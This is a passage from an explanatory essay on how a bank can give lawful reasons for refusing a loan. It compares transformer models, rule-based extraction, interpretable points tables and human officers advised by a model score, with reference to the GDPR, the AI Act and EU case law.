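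At least the applicant can find these errors, because the bank can send her the completed form with the sentence from her file next to each entry. She can show that the model misread a sentence without knowing why it did. When a transformer makes the whole decision, she may see only a higher probability as a result of the same misreading.

The benefit depends on what the transformer has to enter in the form. The number of months in a job is easy to check. If a field is for "financial reliability" and the transformer enters "low", it is again making the decision, and the published rule merely copies that decision. Even a simple field can hide unequal treatment. The transformer might count a woman's months in the job from her return from maternity leave and a man's from the day he was hired. The bank would have to test for this by changing the sex in the file and comparing the completed forms,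 which is much easier than looking for a shift of a few hundredths in a probability.

A fixed rule also can't account for anything the form leaves out. Even if Brandt has worked for the same group of companies for nine years, the rule still adds 8 points for the new job. She would get the loan only if a person reviewed the case and had the power to depart from the rule.

Górski is planning research on a related combination, in which logical rules about common credit cases help a language model write the justification. That might make the letter more reliable. But if a separate transformer still made the decision, the rules in the letter could be correct and still not be the reason she was refused.

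### An interpretable model decides

The bank could also replace the transformer with a short points table that a computer fits to the bank's records of past loans. Such a model is interpretable, meaning that a suitably trained person can follow its workings directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that important decisions should rest on interpretable models. She reasoned that a separate explanation can't match a complicated model in every case, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead of the model.

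Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* agrees that a right to explanation is feasible only with interpretable models, but assumes that they tend to be less accurate. Rudin disputed that assumption for data already organised into meaningful categories, such as income and payment history. The credit-scoring results in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* favour combinations of many decision trees, but they don't settle the dispute, since a model can come first by a very small margin. They also aren't evidence for transformers, which are a different kind of model.

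In lending, choosing a simpler model over a transformer may sacrifice little. Górski cites research showing that banks tend to prefer simpler models that are accurate enough. The Consumer Credit Directive also restricts lenders to relevant and accurate information on the applicant's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. Banks are therefore not allowed to use some of the hints a transformer could pick up from the rest of the text.

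Before deciding, the bank should measure how much accuracy it would lose on its own loans. Suppose that out of 10,000 decisions the transformer gets 800 wrong and the points table 850. Those 50 extra mistakes affect real people. But if the clearer letters prompt 60 applicants to find and correct false records that would otherwise have cost them a loan, the points table leads to fewer mistakes overall. Comparing accuracy on old data wouldn't show this, because the applicants in that data had no chance to correct their records.

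The bank can truthfully tell Brandt her points, the threshold and how each fact entered the total. The table doesn't explain why a missed payment takes off 14 points. It does so because borrowers with missed payments defaulted more often in the past, which is a statistical pattern and not a finding about Brandt. A readable model can also discriminate, as the Finnish company's score did. Scoring by postcode can have a similar effect even if the model doesn't use ethnicity.

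For building permits, job applications and other cases that consist mostly of text, an interpretable model needs the documents converted into categories first. If a language model does the conversion, the bank or authority still has to check how that model interprets the documents.

### A person decides with the model's advice

In this design, an officer reads Brandt's file, sees the model's 0.69 and makes the decision herself. She can state her own reasons, answer questions and take account of the nine years with the same group. The bank can't explain the 0.69 any better than before, and now it also has to know how far the number influenced the officer.

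Górski compares the officer with a Polish judge who appoints an expert. The judge isn't bound by the expert's opinion. Even if she nearly always follows it, she can't simply write that an expert has decided the matter. An officer's letter should likewise give her own reasons. Górski contrasts this with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relied on opaque risk assessments and could give families little explanation beyond the computer's result.

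The AI Act tries to prevent this. Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) explain in *From Regulation to Interaction* that the Act requires that people can interpret a high-risk system's output and that human oversight prevents undue reliance on it. They also find that the Act gives little technical guidance on how to achieve this.

The officer's signature on the letter doesn't establish that she made the decision. Suppose she was going to approve Brandt's loan, but changed her mind after seeing the score of 0.69 and cited the missed payment as her reason. She already knew about the payment, so the score better explains the refusal, even though she may sincerely believe the payment was the reason.

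The letters might look identical whether the officers' judgment or the model's score determines the outcome, but the bank can find out which does by having officers record a provisional decision before they see the score. Suppose that over a year they provisionally approve 400 applicants whose scores turn out to be above 0.5. If they change 300 of these to refusals, the model's score determines the outcome in most of the disputed cases, and the bank "draws strongly" on it in much the sense of the SCHUFA judgment. If they change 20, the officers are making the decisions.

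### What each design has to record

The bank needs different evidence for each design, in addition to the records that allow it to reproduce a model's output:

| Design | Records needed to support the reasons |
|---|---|
| The transformer decides and a tool explains | Every altered file and its score, including those the letter doesn't mention, and the comparison file behind any attribution scores |
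| The transformer reads and a rule decides | Each extracted fact with the sentence it came from, the version of the rule, and any corrections |
| An interpretable model decides | The value and source of each input, the points for it, the version of the table, and the data used to fit it |
| A person decides with advice | The provisional decision and its reasons, the score, the final decision, and what changed the officer's mind |

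For the design with a separate tool, the tests the bank ran but did not report matter as much as those it reported. If the bank tried 30 changes and mentioned one, a supervisor should be able to see whether another would have revealed an unlawful influence. When a person decides, the record must show the order of the entries, because a provisional decision written after the officer has seen the score does not show that the officer judged the case independently.

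### Not automating the refusal

If none of these designs produces adequate reasons, the bank can leave the decision to its staff. Article 22 of the GDPR already treats automation as the exception. Tech Policy Press gives independent reasons to limit automated decisions, so it treats losing some accuracy as less serious.

The Court of Justice excluded a technology partly for this reason in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about screening air passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. The think tank CERRE (2022) reads the judgment as ruling out machine learning for detecting terrorists, because staff must be able to understand the reasons for each alert. That reading is a little broad, since the Court was concerned with self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human review, which a bank's transformer with fixed parameters doesn't do. But the Court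 also worried that people can't challenge a result effectively if nobody can establish why the program produced it, and that concern would apply to Brandt too. CERRE leaves open whether the same protection extends beyond security screening.

A bank could let the model approve clear cases and send all the others to an officer, without the score. Few people demand an explanation for getting a loan, and everyone who was refused would have a person's reasons. But an officer who knew about this arrangement would know that the model hadn't approved any of the files on her desk, and this would influence her much as a bad score would. To prevent that, the bank could mix in files that the model would have approved. If these made up half the pile, she could no longer tell whether the model would have approved Brandt, and she would have to read the page to decide.
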